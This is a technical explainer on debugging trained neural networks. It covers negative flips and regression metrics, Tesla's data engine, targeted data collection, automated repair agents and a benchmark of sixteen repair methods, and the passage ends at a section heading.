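# Fixing neural networks one failure at a time, and why the fixes break other cases

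## What does it mean to debug a trained neural network?

A neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends mostly on many numbers, called weights, which a training procedure sets using examples. Debugging a trained network means changing it so that it stops making a particular kind of mistake, such as missing cyclists in photographs taken at night. Teams usually do this by collecting examples of the mistake and training the network further on them. The new version often gets some inputs wrong that the old version got right, or makes the original mistake again in a slightly different form. Engineers often call this whack-a-mole, after the fairground game in which a new mole pops up whenever the player hits one.

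### Where a network's behaviour comes from

A network consists of layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by weights, adds up the products, applies a fixed function to the sum and passes the result on. Small image classifiers have about a million weights, and large language models have many billions.

Training usually starts from random weights. A loss function compares the network's outputs with the correct answers and returns a single number, which is zero for a perfect match and grows as the outputs get worse. Calculus then gives the gradient, which shows how the loss would respond to a small change in each weight. The training program moves every weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss:

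new weight = old weight − learning rate × gradient

The learning rate is a small constant that sets the size of each step. The program repeats these steps over many batches of examples until the loss stops falling. The lay guide *Language Models* (2023) compares training to a hike downhill in the dark, one small step at a time.

Fine-tuning applies the same training procedure to a network that has already been trained. NIST, the US standards agency, describes it in its *fine-tuning* entry as adapting a pre-trained model to a specific task or domain through further training on data for that task. A team can also use it to correct a mistake by training the network on examples chosen to cover that mistake.

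Nobody writes down the rule by which a neural network decides. When a payroll program deducts the wrong amount of tax, a programmer can step through the code until they find the faulty line. *DeepFD* (2022), a paper on diagnosing faults in training programs, points out that the control flow of the code does not explicitly encode a network's decision logic. A wrong answer depends on a great many weights, most of which also help produce right answers for other inputs, so there is usually no single fault to correct. *Software Engineering for Machine Learning* (Amershi, Begel and colleagues, 2019), a study of software teams at Microsoft, notes that an engineer cannot simply change a model's parameters with a text editor.

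AI agents can now fix some bugs in a trained network by editing its weights directly. Faro, Lopardo and colleagues (2026), in *Bench the Weights*, gave agents 42 networks with bugs planted in their weights, and the best agent recovered an average of 80% of the lost performance. But each network had two or three bugs, each bug could be exactly reversed, and a correct original always existed. When a network learns a mistake from its data, there is no earlier correct version to restore.

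Networks also lack a specification, the written statement of what a program should do for every permitted input. *Feature Interactions on Steroids* (Kästner, Kang and Apel, 2021) treats this as the difference from ordinary software with the widest effects, including effects on testing and debugging. When a specification exists, a bug is any departure from it. A team debugging a network has only individual inputs and the answers that people consider correct for them. The team can show that the network is wrong about, for example, forty particular photographs, but it has no document from which to determine the full extent of the mistake.

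### Broken training and learned mistakes

Debugging a neural network can mean two different things. One is ordinary programming, which here means fixing errors in the code that runs the training. Many of these errors raise no error message, so the program finishes but produces a useless network. *DeepDiagnosis* (2021) describes a tool for such cases. If the weights stay unchanged for several rounds of training, for instance, the tool traces the symptom to a learning rate that is too low or to the wrong optimizer (the routine that applies the updates), and recommends a fix. Ben Braiek and Khomh (2022), in *Testing Feedforward Neural Networks Training Programs*, built a similar tool that checks for signs such as weights that are all zero or that change at an abnormal rate. Faults of this kind are in a specific place, and a programmer can remove them by correcting the code and rerunning it.

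The other job is to correct wrong behaviour that a network has learned even though its training code has no such fault. *Taxonomy of Real Faults in Deep Learning Systems* (2019) gives an unrepresentative training set as one cause. A network trained on few examples of cyclists at night may have minimised its loss correctly and still miss them on the road. This report covers only this second job.

*A Comprehensive Study of Deep Learning Model Fixing Approaches* (You, Mo and colleagues, 2025) makes nearly the same distinction, between repairing the source code of a training program and repairing the model. It defines model fixing as taking a model and a set of inputs it gets wrong, and producing an altered model that gets those inputs right. The definition doesn't cover inputs the model already handled, so a team that takes it alone as the goal can meet it in full while breaking any number of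 other cases. You, Mo and colleagues are well aware of this gap, and much of their study measures the side effects of fixes.

### Counting what a fix repairs and what it breaks

In this report, a patch is any change made to correct a particular known failure, whether to the data, weights, architecture, prompt or surrounding code. Examples include fine-tuning on a few hundred new photographs and adding an instruction to a chatbot's prompt.

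Teams aim patches at slices, which are subsets of inputs that people can describe and measure separately, such as night-time images of cyclists. A slice rarely matches the failure region, the set of inputs on which the model goes wrong in the same way. A network that misses cyclists at night might fail on any small, dim, moving shape. Its failure region would then include some dogs and pedestrians and exclude cyclists under a bright street lamp. The team sees scattered examples from this region, labels them "cyclists at night", and collects data that matches the label.

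To judge a patch, the team runs the old and the new model on the same test inputs. Every input then falls into one of four groups, which *Targeting Negative Flips in Active Learning using Validation Sets* (2024) lists: both models right, both wrong, a positive flip (old wrong, new right) or a negative flip (old right, new wrong). Negative flips are the countable form of regression, which means the loss of behaviour that was correct before a change. (The statistical method called regression has nothing to do with it.)

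Suppose a network gets 100 of 1,000 test inputs wrong. A patch fixes 30 of those errors but makes the network fail on 20 inputs it used to get right.

| | New model right | New model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Old model right | 880 | 20 |
| Old model wrong | 30 | 70 |

Two rates summarise the table. The repair rate is the share of the old model's errors that the new model gets right, here 30 out of 100, or 30%. The negative flip rate (NFR) is the number of negative flips divided by the number of test inputs, here 20 out of 1,000, or 2%. *Positive-Congruent Training* (Yan, Xiong and colleagues, 2020) defined the NFR this way for image classifiers.

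The old model's correct answers are the 880 that both models get right plus the 20 negative flips. The new model's are the same 880 plus the 30 positive flips. Subtract one from the other and the 880 drops out, which leaves an identity that holds for any two models scored right or wrong on the same test set:

change in accuracy = repair rate × old error rate − NFR

With the numbers above, the change in accuracy is 0.30 × 0.10 − 0.02 = 0.01. Accuracy rises from 90% to 91%, but the team has created 20 new failures. A report that gives only the accuracy would look the same if the patch had repaired 10 failures and broken no other inputs, or repaired all 100 failures and broken 90 other inputs.

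The identity also implies that the fewer errors a model has left, the fewer correct outputs a fix can break before it lowers overall accuracy. If a better network makes 20 errors on 1,000 inputs, a patch with the same two rates repairs 6 errors and breaks 20 inputs, so accuracy falls by 1.4 points.

Studies don't all use the same denominators. Some divide negative flips by the old model's correct answers, which would turn the 2% above into 2.2%. The repair rate is a bigger problem. The formula in the paper by You and colleagues divides by all test inputs, but the paper reports repair rates above 20% for a digit classifier that was already 97.9% accurate. At most 2.1% of the inputs could be repaired, so the figures make sense only as shares of the old model's errors.

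Comparing networks of different quality takes one more step, because the NFR can never exceed the new model's error rate, and a very accurate model will have a low NFR almost whatever happens. Yan and colleagues therefore also report a relative NFR:

relative NFR = NFR ÷ ((1 − old error rate) × new error rate)

The denominator is the NFR we would expect if the two models' mistakes were independent. In the worked example, it is 0.90 × 0.09 = 0.081, or 81 flips per 1,000 inputs. The patch caused 20, so its relative NFR is about 25%.

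Yan and colleagues stress that a low error rate and a low NFR are separate goals. Shipping the old model again gives an NFR of zero but fixes nothing. They also found negative flips between two networks with the same architecture and training data but different random starting weights. Such unintended changes on retraining are called churn. *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (2025) illustrates that the inputs most at risk are typically those near a decision boundary, where a small shift is enough to change the answer.

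How much 20 new failures matter depends on which inputs they affect and who relied on the old answers. If all 20 belong to a slice of 50 photographs of pedestrians with umbrellas, and none of the 30 repairs do, accuracy on that slice drops by 40 points while overall accuracy rises. You et al. describe doctors who have learned from experience when to trust a diagnostic model. An update that is better on average can fail on cases they have learned not to check.

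### Three patterns behind one nickname

People use "whack-a-mole" to describe at least three different problems, and a remedy for one may not help with another. A hypothetical driver-assistance network that misses some cyclists can illustrate all three.

A fix causes a regression when it breaks cases the network used to handle correctly. For example, suppose a team fine-tunes a network on night-time photographs of cyclists. The network now detects cyclists at night but begins to miss pedestrians with umbrellas in daylight, whom it used to detect reliably. This happens because of interference, in which a weight update made for one input changes the output for other inputs that pass through the same weights.

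In displacement, a fix replaces one wrong rule with another. The team discovers that the network was detecting cyclists by the painted bicycle lane beneath them. This is a shortcut, a rule that works on the training data but is not the one the developers intended. The team adds photographs of cyclists on ordinary roads, but nearly all of these cyclists wear helmets, so the network starts relying on the helmet instead of the lane.

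In recurrence, the same failure returns in a variant the fix did not cover. The team's night-time photographs all come from dry evenings, so the patched network detects cyclists on dry nights but still misses them in the rain. The photographs covered only some of the conditions in which the network failed. The fix did not break anything that used to work, and the network did not learn a new rule.

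These patterns appear differently in a table of flips. Regression shows up directly, as long as the test set contains the cases that broke. Recurrence appears among the inputs that both models get wrong, or not at all if the test set has no photographs of cyclists in the rain. Displacement is harder to identify because the table shows only part of it. A bareheaded cyclist in a bicycle lane goes from detected to missed, which counts as a negative flip, so the episode is partly a regression. A bareheaded cyclist on an ordinary road was missed before and is still missed, so the table records no change, even though the failure has a new cause and the next patch would have to be different.

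### "Changing anything changes everything"

Sculley, Holt and colleagues at Google gave an early engineering statement of the problem in 2015. Their paper, *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems*, borrowed the idea of technical debt from ordinary software, where it means the later maintenance work a team takes on by moving quickly now. They argued that machine-learning systems have all the usual debt plus some of their own, which is hard to see because it lies in the system as a whole rather than in any piece of code.

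Their main example is entanglement. If a model uses input signals x₁ to xₙ and the distribution of values in x₁ changes, the weights on all the other signals may change too. Adding or removing a signal can have the same effect. They named this the CACE principle, for "Changing Anything Changes Everything", and extended it to training settings, sampling methods and data selection. Data selection includes the most common patch, which is adding examples of a failure to the training set.

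Taken literally, the principle is an overstatement, since 880 of the 900 correct answers in the worked example above stayed correct. Sculley and colleagues were writing from experience and measured no flip rates. The principle is defensible if it means that nobody can promise in advance that a change will stay local. A programmer who edits one well-isolated function can usually give a good reason why the rest of the program will behave as before, but a team that retrains a network has to test it to find out.

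Four years later Amershi and colleagues reported much the same from Microsoft, after 14 interviews and a survey that 551 employees answered. They described systems of several models in which improving one part can make the whole system worse, because the other parts were tuned to the old version, including its mistakes. This support is weaker than it looks from the number of participants, because the survey answers are self-reported and Amershi and colleagues cite the Google paper as background, so the two papers are not fully independent.

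Sculley and colleagues suggested measuring performance separately on each slice of the data, which helps a team notice damage but does not prevent it. They also suggested splitting the task among separate models, which can work where the task divides naturally. But when the system combines the models' answers, improving one model may make the combined result worse if its remaining errors are more correlated with those of the other models.

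Sculley and colleagues warned against what they called a correction cascade. A team has a model that solves problem A and needs a solution to a slightly different problem, so it trains a small second model to correct the first one's output. This is quick and leaves the original unchanged. But the correction now depends on the original's particular mistakes, and a third model may soon depend on the correction. The team can eventually reach an "improvement deadlock", in which making any single component more accurate makes the whole system worse. Sculley and colleagues suggested either training the original model to make the corrections itself, with added input features that distinguish the cases, or accepting the extra work of a separate model for the new problem.

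## How do teams find failures and fix them in practice?

For the driver-assistance network that misses cyclists at night, the usual repair loop would go like this:

1. Collect failures from use. The team pulls recordings in which the driver braked hard while the network reported a clear road.
2. Sort them into slices. People or another model group the failures by what they have in common, and "cyclists at night" turns out to be a large group.
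3. Confirm that the failure is systematic. The team runs the network on fresh photographs of cyclists at night and checks that it misses many of those too.
4. Find or make matching data. The team searches its recordings for similar scenes, or generates artificial ones, and labels them.
5. Retrain the network on the old and new data together, or fine-tune it on the new data with some replay (earlier training examples mixed in).
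6. Test the new version on failures that the team kept out of training, and on a regression set, the previously correct cases that the team retests after every change.
7. Release the new version if it passes both tests. Otherwise roll back, which means returning to the previous version, and try again.

The confirmation in step 3 guards against mistaking chance errors for a real weakness. Suppose a network gets 10% of all inputs wrong, and a team checks 100 slices of ten images each. Even if the network is equally good on every slice, about one slice will show four or more errors by chance. If the team collects more data to fix that slice, it will be trying to fix a weakness that doesn't exist. The slice would probably score better on fresh images without the new data, but the team may credit the data for the improvement.

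### Tesla's data engine

The best-known version of this loop is Tesla's "data engine", which Andrej Karpathy, then the company's director of AI, described in talks in 2020 and 2021. The blog post *How Tesla uses neural network at scale in production* (phucnsp, 2020) describes the steps for one new task, detecting caution lights. Engineers label a first batch of images, write a first set of tests and train the network. If the network fails the tests, they send customers' cars a "trigger", a rough detector that sends back images that may show the failure. It can be rough because people label the images afterwards. The engineers add these images to the training set, retrain, write more tests and repeat until the network passes. Karpathy said the process had raised accuracy from around 40% to 99%.

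Tesla put as much work into the tests as into the training data. For stop signs, it kept separate scores for heavy rain or snow, tilted signs and partly hidden signs, and it ran the loop on each of these slices in turn. Separate scores can help a team catch failures that come back, but only in the conditions it tracks.

By 2021 Tesla was using the loop to build a network that judged distance and speed from cameras alone. According to TechTalks' *Tesla AI chief explains why self-driving cars don’t need lidar* (2021), the team spent four months developing more than 200 triggers. Some fired when the cameras disagreed with each other or with the radar. Others fired on difficult scenes, such as tunnel entrances and cars with objects on the roof. Tesla ran each new version in customers' cars in "shadow mode", where the network processed real traffic without controlling the car, and compared its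 output with the older network, the radar and the driver's behaviour. After seven rounds the dataset held a million ten-second videos.

Shadow mode finds possible failures without anyone labelling the video first, because any disagreement between the networks, the radar and the driver may indicate one. But it can't detect a failure when both networks and the radar miss a cyclist on the pavement and the driver has no reason to react. The triggers for difficult scenes depend on somebody thinking of the scene first. When a listener asked whether Tesla could automate the triggers, Karpathy answered that a person has to intuit that something like a tunnel entrance is hard.

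A single fix can take a lot of data. 42how's *Robots self driving technology and supercomputing centers* (2022) reports that at Tesla's AI Day in 2022, Kate Park of the Autopilot team presented the problem of judging whether a vehicle that slows down at a junction has stopped. Tesla collected 14,000 similar videos for this judgement, from customers' cars and from simulation.

The accounts by phucnsp and TechTalks are good evidence of how Tesla organised repair, but neither gives the number of previously correct cases that a fix broke.

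Driving companies have published little about how they repaired their networks in 2025 and 2026. Tesla's more recent material concerns validation. Its *Article 39*, a dashboard on its supervised driving system that was online in September 2026, describes drives on fixed routes in six European cities, with results split by weather and time of day. The fixed routes make sense because, as Tesla explains, customers choose when to switch the system on, so data from ordinary use may overrepresent some roads and conditions. Repeating the routes after each update would also give a team a regression set, though a small one compared with everything customers' cars encounter.

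### Changing the architecture

If a network has no way to use more data, the team has to change its architecture (the arrangement of inputs, layers and outputs) or its loss function. The right change depends on why the network fails.

If the objects are too small, the team can raise the input resolution. Many networks shrink each camera frame before processing it. Suppose a distant cyclist is 12 pixels wide in the original frame. If the network halves the frame's width and height, the cyclist becomes six pixels wide, and extra night-time photographs will not restore the lost detail. Using the full frame means processing four times as many pixels. It also doubles the width and height of every nearby object in pixels, so the team has to retrain on ordinary scenes as well as distant cyclists.

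If the network has no output for the right answer, it needs another output head, a small group of layers at the end of the network that produces one kind of answer, such as the position of the lane lines. A network without an output for caution lights can't label one, however many appear in its training data. Tesla had templates for families of similar tasks, so its staff could add a detector for a new kind of landmark without designing it from scratch.

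An extra sensor or feature helps when the input lacks information the network needs. A single dark image may not show how far away a cyclist is, while radar or the previous few frames might. Tesla added layers that combine the views of several cameras and smooth the result over time, replacing a hand-written program that stitched the views together. But it also removed the radar. Karpathy said the camera network had become a hundred times better than the radar, which was starting to "contribute noise".

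Reweighting the loss helps when the training set contains the right examples but too few of them. If one training image in 1,000 shows a cyclist at night, mistakes on those images hardly affect the total loss. Multiplying the loss on those images by 50 gives them nearly 5% of the total weight. The other images then count for slightly less, and any wrong label among the night-time cyclist images counts 50 times as much.

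In a driving network these changes rarely stay within one task, because the heads share a backbone. This is the large group of earlier layers that turns pixels into features for all the heads to use. Tesla's network had heads for lane lines, road signs, crosswalks and much else, with perhaps thousands of subtasks according to phucnsp. Karpathy's reason for sharing was cost, since Tesla could not afford a separate network for each output. In training, each task contributes its own gradient, and the shared weights move by the weighted sum:

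new shared weights = old shared weights − learning rate × (w₁ × lane gradient + w₂ × sign gradient + w₃ × cyclist gradient + …)

Raising w₃ to fix the failures on cyclists shifts the shared weights towards values that suit the cyclist task, so the lane and sign heads receive different features from the ones they learned to use. A team can avoid this by freezing the backbone and training only the cyclist head. The other heads' outputs then don't change, but the cyclist head can only use the features the backbone already supplies. Tesla combined the two approaches. According to the newsletter Dynamically Typed, its engineers worked on separate heads in parallel and then retrained the shared backbone together. About 20 people were training parts of the network in 2021, and one engineer's fix can damage a colleague's task during the joint retraining.

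### How much targeted data repairs

Most fixes still consist of new data, and two studies measured the effect of choosing that data carefully. In *Data-Centric Debugging*, Singla, Chegini and colleagues (2022) ran an early controlled test on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. They picked 160 classes on which 20 accurate models did badly, then gathered test images that one network misclassified in those classes. They used 1,031 of these images to search for new training data and kept another 719 for testing.

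Singla and colleagues searched for new training images in a pool of about 952,000 from the photo site Flickr. These images were labelled only with the search terms that had found them, and many of the labels were wrong. For each of the 1,031 failures, they added 46 images that looked similar and had the matching search term. They measured similarity by comparing the features that another network computed for each image. They then trained a network on the 47,426 new images together with the original training set.

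The new network got 29.6% of the 719 held-out failures right. The original network scored 0% on them because the set consisted of its own mistakes. A fairer comparison is a network trained with 47,426 random pool images from the same classes, which got 20.2% right. Choosing similar images corrected about 68 more of the 719 failures than choosing random ones. It is unclear how much of the 20.2% comes from the extra data, because retraining on the original data alone would also have corrected some of these errors through churn, and the comparison does not include such a run.

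Singla and colleagues describe the network's general performance as maintained. On the ImageNet test images for the 160 classes, accuracy even rose from 62.9% to 64.6%. But their percentages also make it possible to work out the negative flips. The 719 failures were all the errors in a set of 1,668 images, so the original network had 949 right. The new network had 1,065 right, a gain of 116. Since it repaired 213 of the old errors, it must have broken 97 of the old correct answers. The same calculation works for the other two networks:

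| Images added to the training set | Old errors repaired (of 719) | Correct answers broken (of 949) |
|---|---|---|
| Whole pool, about 952,000 | 166 | 217 |
| Random selection, 47,426 | 145 | 113 |
| Similar to known failures, 47,426 | 213 | 97 |

The targeted data did best in both columns, which supports the method. But about one in ten correct answers became wrong. Churn probably explains many of these changes.

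Adding the whole pool reduced accuracy the most, from 62.9% to 49.2% on the ImageNet test images for these classes, even though Singla and colleagues reweighted the classes to keep their original balance. Reweighting can correct for having too many images of a class, but not for wrong labels.

A team that cannot find suitable images may be able to generate them. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tried this in *SafeFix* on two tasks, including detecting lipstick in portraits of celebrities. One AI model proposed attributes such as hair colour and facial expression, and another sorted the portraits by them. The researchers then flagged every slice that made up less than 5% of the data and had accuracy more than one percentage point below average. An image generator edited training photographs to show the flagged attribute, for example by turning black hair red, while keeping the outlines and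 the original label. Another AI model discarded faulty edits, and the network trained on the old and new images together.

Adding 1,000 generated images to 80,000 real ones raised the accuracy of a ResNet (a common type of image classifier) from 90.7% to 91.7%. Adding 10,000 instead gave practically the same result. The number of flagged slices fell from ten to four. On the second task, recognising ten kinds of object, adding 100 generated images raised accuracy on pink objects from 69.9% to 74.8% and on objects with a fabric texture from 65.9% to 75.6%. Accuracy stayed the same on objects in front of rocks, which the new images did not target.

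These gains rest on few images. The second task had 2,600 validation images, and the figures for pink objects correspond to 72 correct answers out of 103 before the repair and 77 after. Xu and colleagues also measured the repair on the same validation images in which they had found the weak slices. A slice chosen for its bad score may have been partly unlucky and will tend to do better with the next network, so some of the improvement may not be repair. Testing on separate failures, as Singla and colleagues did, avoids this problem.

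*SafeFix* also recommends that teams diagnose a failure before adding data to fix it. For a network with the CLIP architecture, portraits with yellow hair and with red hair were both rare, but only yellow hair had unusually low accuracy. Adding generated yellow-hair images raised accuracy on yellow hair by 5.14 points, while adding generated red-hair images lowered accuracy on red hair by 0.81 points. The advice is good, but this result supports it only weakly. A rare slice in this task has fewer than 1,000 validation images, so 0.81 points is a net loss of at most eight correct predictions, which churn could easily produce.

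### An automated loop with a limit on regressions

AI agents can now run the whole process of finding and fixing failures. *Pioneer Agent* (Atreja, White and colleagues, 2026) describes one that repairs small language models already in use. Claude Sonnet 4.6, a large language model, does the engineer's work of reading the logs, grouping the failures, writing training data, starting the training runs and choosing which version to keep. The researchers work at Fastino Labs, which sells such models, so they have a commercial interest in the results.

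The agent first separates failures that training could fix from those with another cause, such as a badly written prompt or an ambiguous question. For each group of fixable failures, it writes new inputs that should trigger the same mistake and runs the deployed model on them to check whether they do. The inputs that fail also provide material for training.

The training data has up to three parts. Corrected cases make up 40–60%. Another 25–35% are hard negatives, which are inputs that resemble a failure but need a different answer. For example, if a model confuses requests to translate something with requests to change the app's language, the agent writes examples of each that sound like the other, so that fixing one mistake doesn't cause the opposite one. The remaining 10–20% is replayed from the model's earlier training data, which helps preserve what the model could already do. The agent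 leaves out replay if the model hasn't been fine-tuned before.

By default, a new version must get at least 96% of the failures right and may break at most two cases in the regression set. Atreja and colleagues chose a count over a percentage because a percentage would permit more regressions on a larger test set, and they think even one systematic regression deserves investigation. However, a fixed count is easy to satisfy when the regression set is small. The agent also applies the limit to the previous version's test set. Each round may still break two cases, and the check covers only the previous version, so Atreja and colleagues overstate the protection when they argue that performance can never fall from one round to the next.

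Every training run starts from the base model rather than from the latest repaired version. The model's behaviour then depends on a single dataset instead of a series of updates, and the team can undo a bad change by going back to the previous dataset. The drawback is that the model has to learn everything again in each run. If it was fine-tuned earlier, the run includes only a 10–20% sample of that data, which has to represent the rest.

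Atreja and colleagues tested the agent in seven scenarios against "naive retraining", which trains on everything in the logs. They corrupted a growing share of the logged inputs, up to 40%. About 30% of the noisy failures got no correction, so the naive model trained on its own wrong answers. About half of the most harmful inputs came with a wrong correction. According to the paper's abstract, naive retraining "degrades by up to 43 points".

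In the tables, however, the 43 points are the final gap between the agent's model and the naive one on trivia questions, 76.1% against 33.1%. The naive model had started at 34.0%, so it lost only 0.9 points. The gap was already 39.5 points before any corrupted logs arrived. The largest fall in accuracy from naive retraining was nine points, from 71.6% to 62.6% on school mathematics problems.

A separate test on the mathematics problems used correct labels throughout. The untrained model scored 56.6%, naive retraining raised this to 64.4%, and the agent reached 72.2%. Training only on clean examples gave 71.2%, so most of the agent's advantage over naive retraining in this test could have come from leaving out the corrupted inputs.

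One example is a classifier that sorts users' requests into 30 categories, such as translation or flight status. It misclassified 453 of 2,999 requests from a public dataset. Many of the failures had an obvious pattern. For example, it put 39 of 40 misclassified questions about flight status in the category "time", apparently because such questions often begin with "how long". The agent wrote 1,254 training examples, and the retrained model got 450 of the 453 failures right. The run took an hour and cost about $3.50.

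The 99.3% is the share of known failures that the model now gets right, not its accuracy on all requests. The training data apparently included corrected versions of the same failures, so the figure may partly reflect memorisation. The evidence on regressions is also limited, because the agent retested only 198 of the 2,546 requests that the old model had handled correctly. The new model got one of them wrong. At that rate, it would get about 13 of the full set wrong.

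Of the three remaining failures, one had a wrong label in the dataset. The agent wrote 17 more examples to fix the other two and retrained, but the score on the failures dropped from 99.3% to 98.5%, a loss of about four requests out of 453. The agent then rolled back to the previous version. Its own guidelines recommend only two or three new examples per remaining failure pattern at this level of accuracy.

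Atreja and colleagues attribute the drop to interference from the new examples. They may be right, but the second version also came from a new training run on the base model, and churn between two runs could account for a difference of four requests. Training several times on the original 1,254 examples would show how much the score varies when the data stays the same. The agent was right to roll back in either case, because it already had a better version.

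## How often does a fix break something that worked?

In the first large comparison of methods for repairing neural networks, You and colleagues applied 16 published methods to the same five image classifiers. They counted the errors each method fixed and the correct answers it broke. Of the 63 combinations of method and classifier that gave a usable network, only 11 fixed more than 5% of the errors without lowering overall accuracy.

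### Sixteen methods on five classifiers

The methods differ in how much of the network they change. Six retrain or adjust all of it. HUDD, for example, groups the failures by what happened inside the network, picks similar images from a pool of spare data and retrains on them. Apricot trains about 20 extra networks on different parts of the training set. For each failing image, it moves the faulty network's weights towards those of the extra networks that get the image right and away from those of the networks that get it wrong. Two methods work on particular layers and solve for a small change that corrects the failures. One of these, REASSURE, attaches a small patch network for the region around each failure. The remaining eight look for the individual weights most responsible for the failures and change only those.

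Earlier papers had tested these methods on different datasets, and some had used test images for the repair itself. You et al. used separate images for repair and scoring. They ran each combination three times and averaged the results. They started with 36 methods but dropped 19 that they could not obtain, reproduce or adapt.

The simplest of the five classifiers classifies handwritten digits from MNIST with 97.9% accuracy. The most complex has 249 layers and classifies ImageNet photographs with 71.7% accuracy. The other three classify faces (UTKFace) and small photographs of ten kinds of object (CIFAR10, and CIFAR10S, a variant that mixes colour and grey images).

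The 63 combinations leave out 17 of the 80 possible pairings of 16 methods with five classifiers. In 12 of the 17, the method did not suit the network or crashed. In the other five, it ran, but accuracy fell by more than 10%. Those five are failed repairs, and counting them would make the result 11 out of 68. All five came from methods that change the whole network, so leaving them out makes that group's averages look better than they should.

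At least five of the 11 successes were on the digit classifier, and a success could still break many inputs.

### Turning the percentages into counts

The accuracy identity (change in accuracy = repair rate × old error rate − NFR) lets us work out how many inputs each method fixed and broke. On CIFAR10S, for example, Apricot had a repair rate of 2.62% and an NFR of 1.33%, and the old error rate was 34.46%. Accuracy should change by 0.0262 × 34.46 − 1.33 = −0.43 points. It did fall by 0.43 points, from 65.54% to 65.11%, which confirms that the reported repair rates are shares of the old errors.

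These are approximate counts for eight of the combinations:

| Method | Test set | Errors before | Fixed | Broken | Change in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apricot | MNIST, 5,000 images | 105 | 78 | 20 | +1.2 |
| INNER | MNIST, 5,000 images | 105 | 23 | 89 | −1.3 |
| Apricot | CIFAR10, 5,000 images | 689 | 254 | 269 | −0.3 |
| I-REPAIR | CIFAR10, 5,000 images | 689 | 135 | 368 | −4.7 |
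| HUDD | CIFAR10S, 10,000 images | 3,446 | 987 | 659 | +3.3 |
| Editable Training | CIFAR10S, 10,000 images | 3,446 | 1,240 | 1,245 | −0.1 |
| Apricot | CIFAR10S, 10,000 images | 3,446 | 90 | 133 | −0.4 |
| Arachne | ImageNet, 25,000 images | 7,075 | 24 | 28 | 0.0 |

HUDD's result on CIFAR10S is one of the best in the study, but HUDD still turned 659 correct answers into wrong ones. That is 10% of the answers the old network got right, about the same share as in the ImageNet experiment by Singla and colleagues. The accuracy figures for Editable Training and Arachne look almost identical, but Editable Training changed whether about 2,500 of 10,000 answers were correct, while Arachne did so for about 50 of 25,000.

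I-REPAIR is a useful test of whether changing only some of a network's weights limits the side effects. It uses gradients to find the weights that matter more to the failures than to correct answers, and trains only those. On CIFAR10, it broke almost three inputs for each one it fixed. You et al. attribute this to its aggressive updates, which fit the few failing examples too closely.

INNER fixed more than a fifth of the digit classifier's errors and still lowered its accuracy, because there were only 105 errors to fix.

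### Fixing more usually means breaking more

The averages for the three groups of methods follow the same trade-off, though not perfectly:

| What the method changes | Repair rate | NFR | Relative change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole network | 14.82% | 1.94% | +0.17% |
| Particular layers | 5.99% | 0.94% | −0.50% |
| Individual weights | 7.32% | 1.72% | −1.01% |

Dividing the NFR by the repair rate gives the old error rate at which a fix would leave accuracy unchanged. This is about 13% for methods that change the whole network and about 23% for those that change individual weights. These figures are rough, because the averages mix datasets and not every method ran on every dataset. But they suggest that either kind of method would lower the accuracy of a network with a 5% error rate, unless the method did much better than average.

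Among single methods, Editable Training is in the top group for repair and the bottom group for NFR. GenMuNN, which makes small random changes to suspicious weights, broke nothing and fixed nothing on four of the five classifiers. Part of this pattern is unavoidable, since a method that changes no answers scores zero on both measures. The number of inputs fixed for each one broken is more informative, and it varies a lot. Apricot fixed about four for each one broken on MNIST, but less than one on CIFAR10.

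Gentler training also broke fewer cases that had worked. DeepRepair, which fine-tunes the network on generated images that resemble the failures, had an average NFR of 0.48%, compared with 2.25% for Apricot.

Counting flips misses some damage. You et al. also attacked each network with tiny changes to the images, chosen to cause a wrong answer. INNER raised the success rate of these attacks on the digit classifier from about 81% to 99.7%. HUDD made the network easier to attack on every dataset, including CIFAR10S, where it improved accuracy most. A layer method called 3M-DNN worsened a measure of unequal treatment between racial groups by 44% on the face classifier.

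You et al. then tried keeping the old network and combining its output with the repaired network's. Soft voting averages the two networks' confidence scores. In hard voting, each network votes for one answer and the more confident network breaks ties, which with only two networks means it settles every disagreement. Three other versions first adjust the confidence scores to make them comparable.

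They tested this on five repaired networks and give the results for one, the face classifier after repair with Apricot. The repaired network alone had a negative flip rate (NFR) of 1.92%, meaning that about 38 of 1,976 faces went from right to wrong. Combining the old and repaired networks lowered the NFR, the attack success rate and the unfairness measure, while accuracy stayed fairly high. But the system has to run both networks on every input, and it loses a repair whenever the old network is more confident in its wrong answer than the repaired network is in its right one. You et al. describe these methods as treating symptoms rather than causes.

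### Twenty-six fixed and 304 broken

All 16 methods were for image classifiers. *Towards Interpreting Any Residual Stream Direction by Scaling Activation Inversion* (De Schamphelaere, Vazquez and colleagues, 2026) reports a more extreme case from research on the inner workings of language models.

As a language model reads, it represents the text at each layer as a long list of numbers. Researchers can find fixed combinations of these numbers, called features, that grow large for one kind of text. One feature grows large at the word "perpetuate". De Schamphelaere and colleagues trained a copy of the language model Qwen3.6-27B to work in reverse. Given a feature, the copy has to write text that makes the feature large. It fails if none of its eight attempts pushes the feature above a set threshold.

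The trained model failed on 231 of 1,998 randomly chosen features, or 11.6%. Most of the failures were on rare features, many of which respond to a position in a structure such as a list or table. The researchers then collected real text that activates the failing features and trained the model further on it. They tried this with failing features in general, then with only selected kinds of failure, and then with those kinds plus replay of features the model could already handle.

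| Further training on | Features fixed | Features broken | Share failing afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failing features in general | 26 | 304 | 25.5% |
| Selected kinds of failure | 21 | 581 | 39.6% |
| Selected kinds, with replay | 19 | 417 | 31.5% |

The general run fixed 11% of the failures and broke 17% of the features that had worked. De Schamphelaere and colleagues write that replay "halves the damage", but their counts fall from 581 to 417, a reduction of 28%. Training with replay also fixed no more features than training without it.

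The model did not even learn the cases it trained on. In the run on selected kinds without replay, its failure rate on the 195 features that contributed training text rose from 87.7% to 90.8%. On the 1,754 features unrelated to the selected failures, the rate rose from 0.9% to 32.3%. The model's texts also became vague. Two texts written for the same feature were hardly more alike than two written for different features.

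This rate of damage is probably not typical. When the researchers gave another language model 16 example passages instead of the feature itself, it wrote text that activated many of the features the trained model had failed on. Suitable text therefore exists for those features, but the feature alone may not contain enough information to produce it. If so, the extra training pushed the model toward answers it could not derive from its input, and the updates could only disturb what it already did well. The change of training method may also have contributed. The original model's training had ended with reinforcement learning, which rewarded it for activating the feature, while the repair runs trained it to imitate given texts. Further imitation training only on features it already handled would have shown how much damage the method does by itself.

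### Flips when a whole model is replaced

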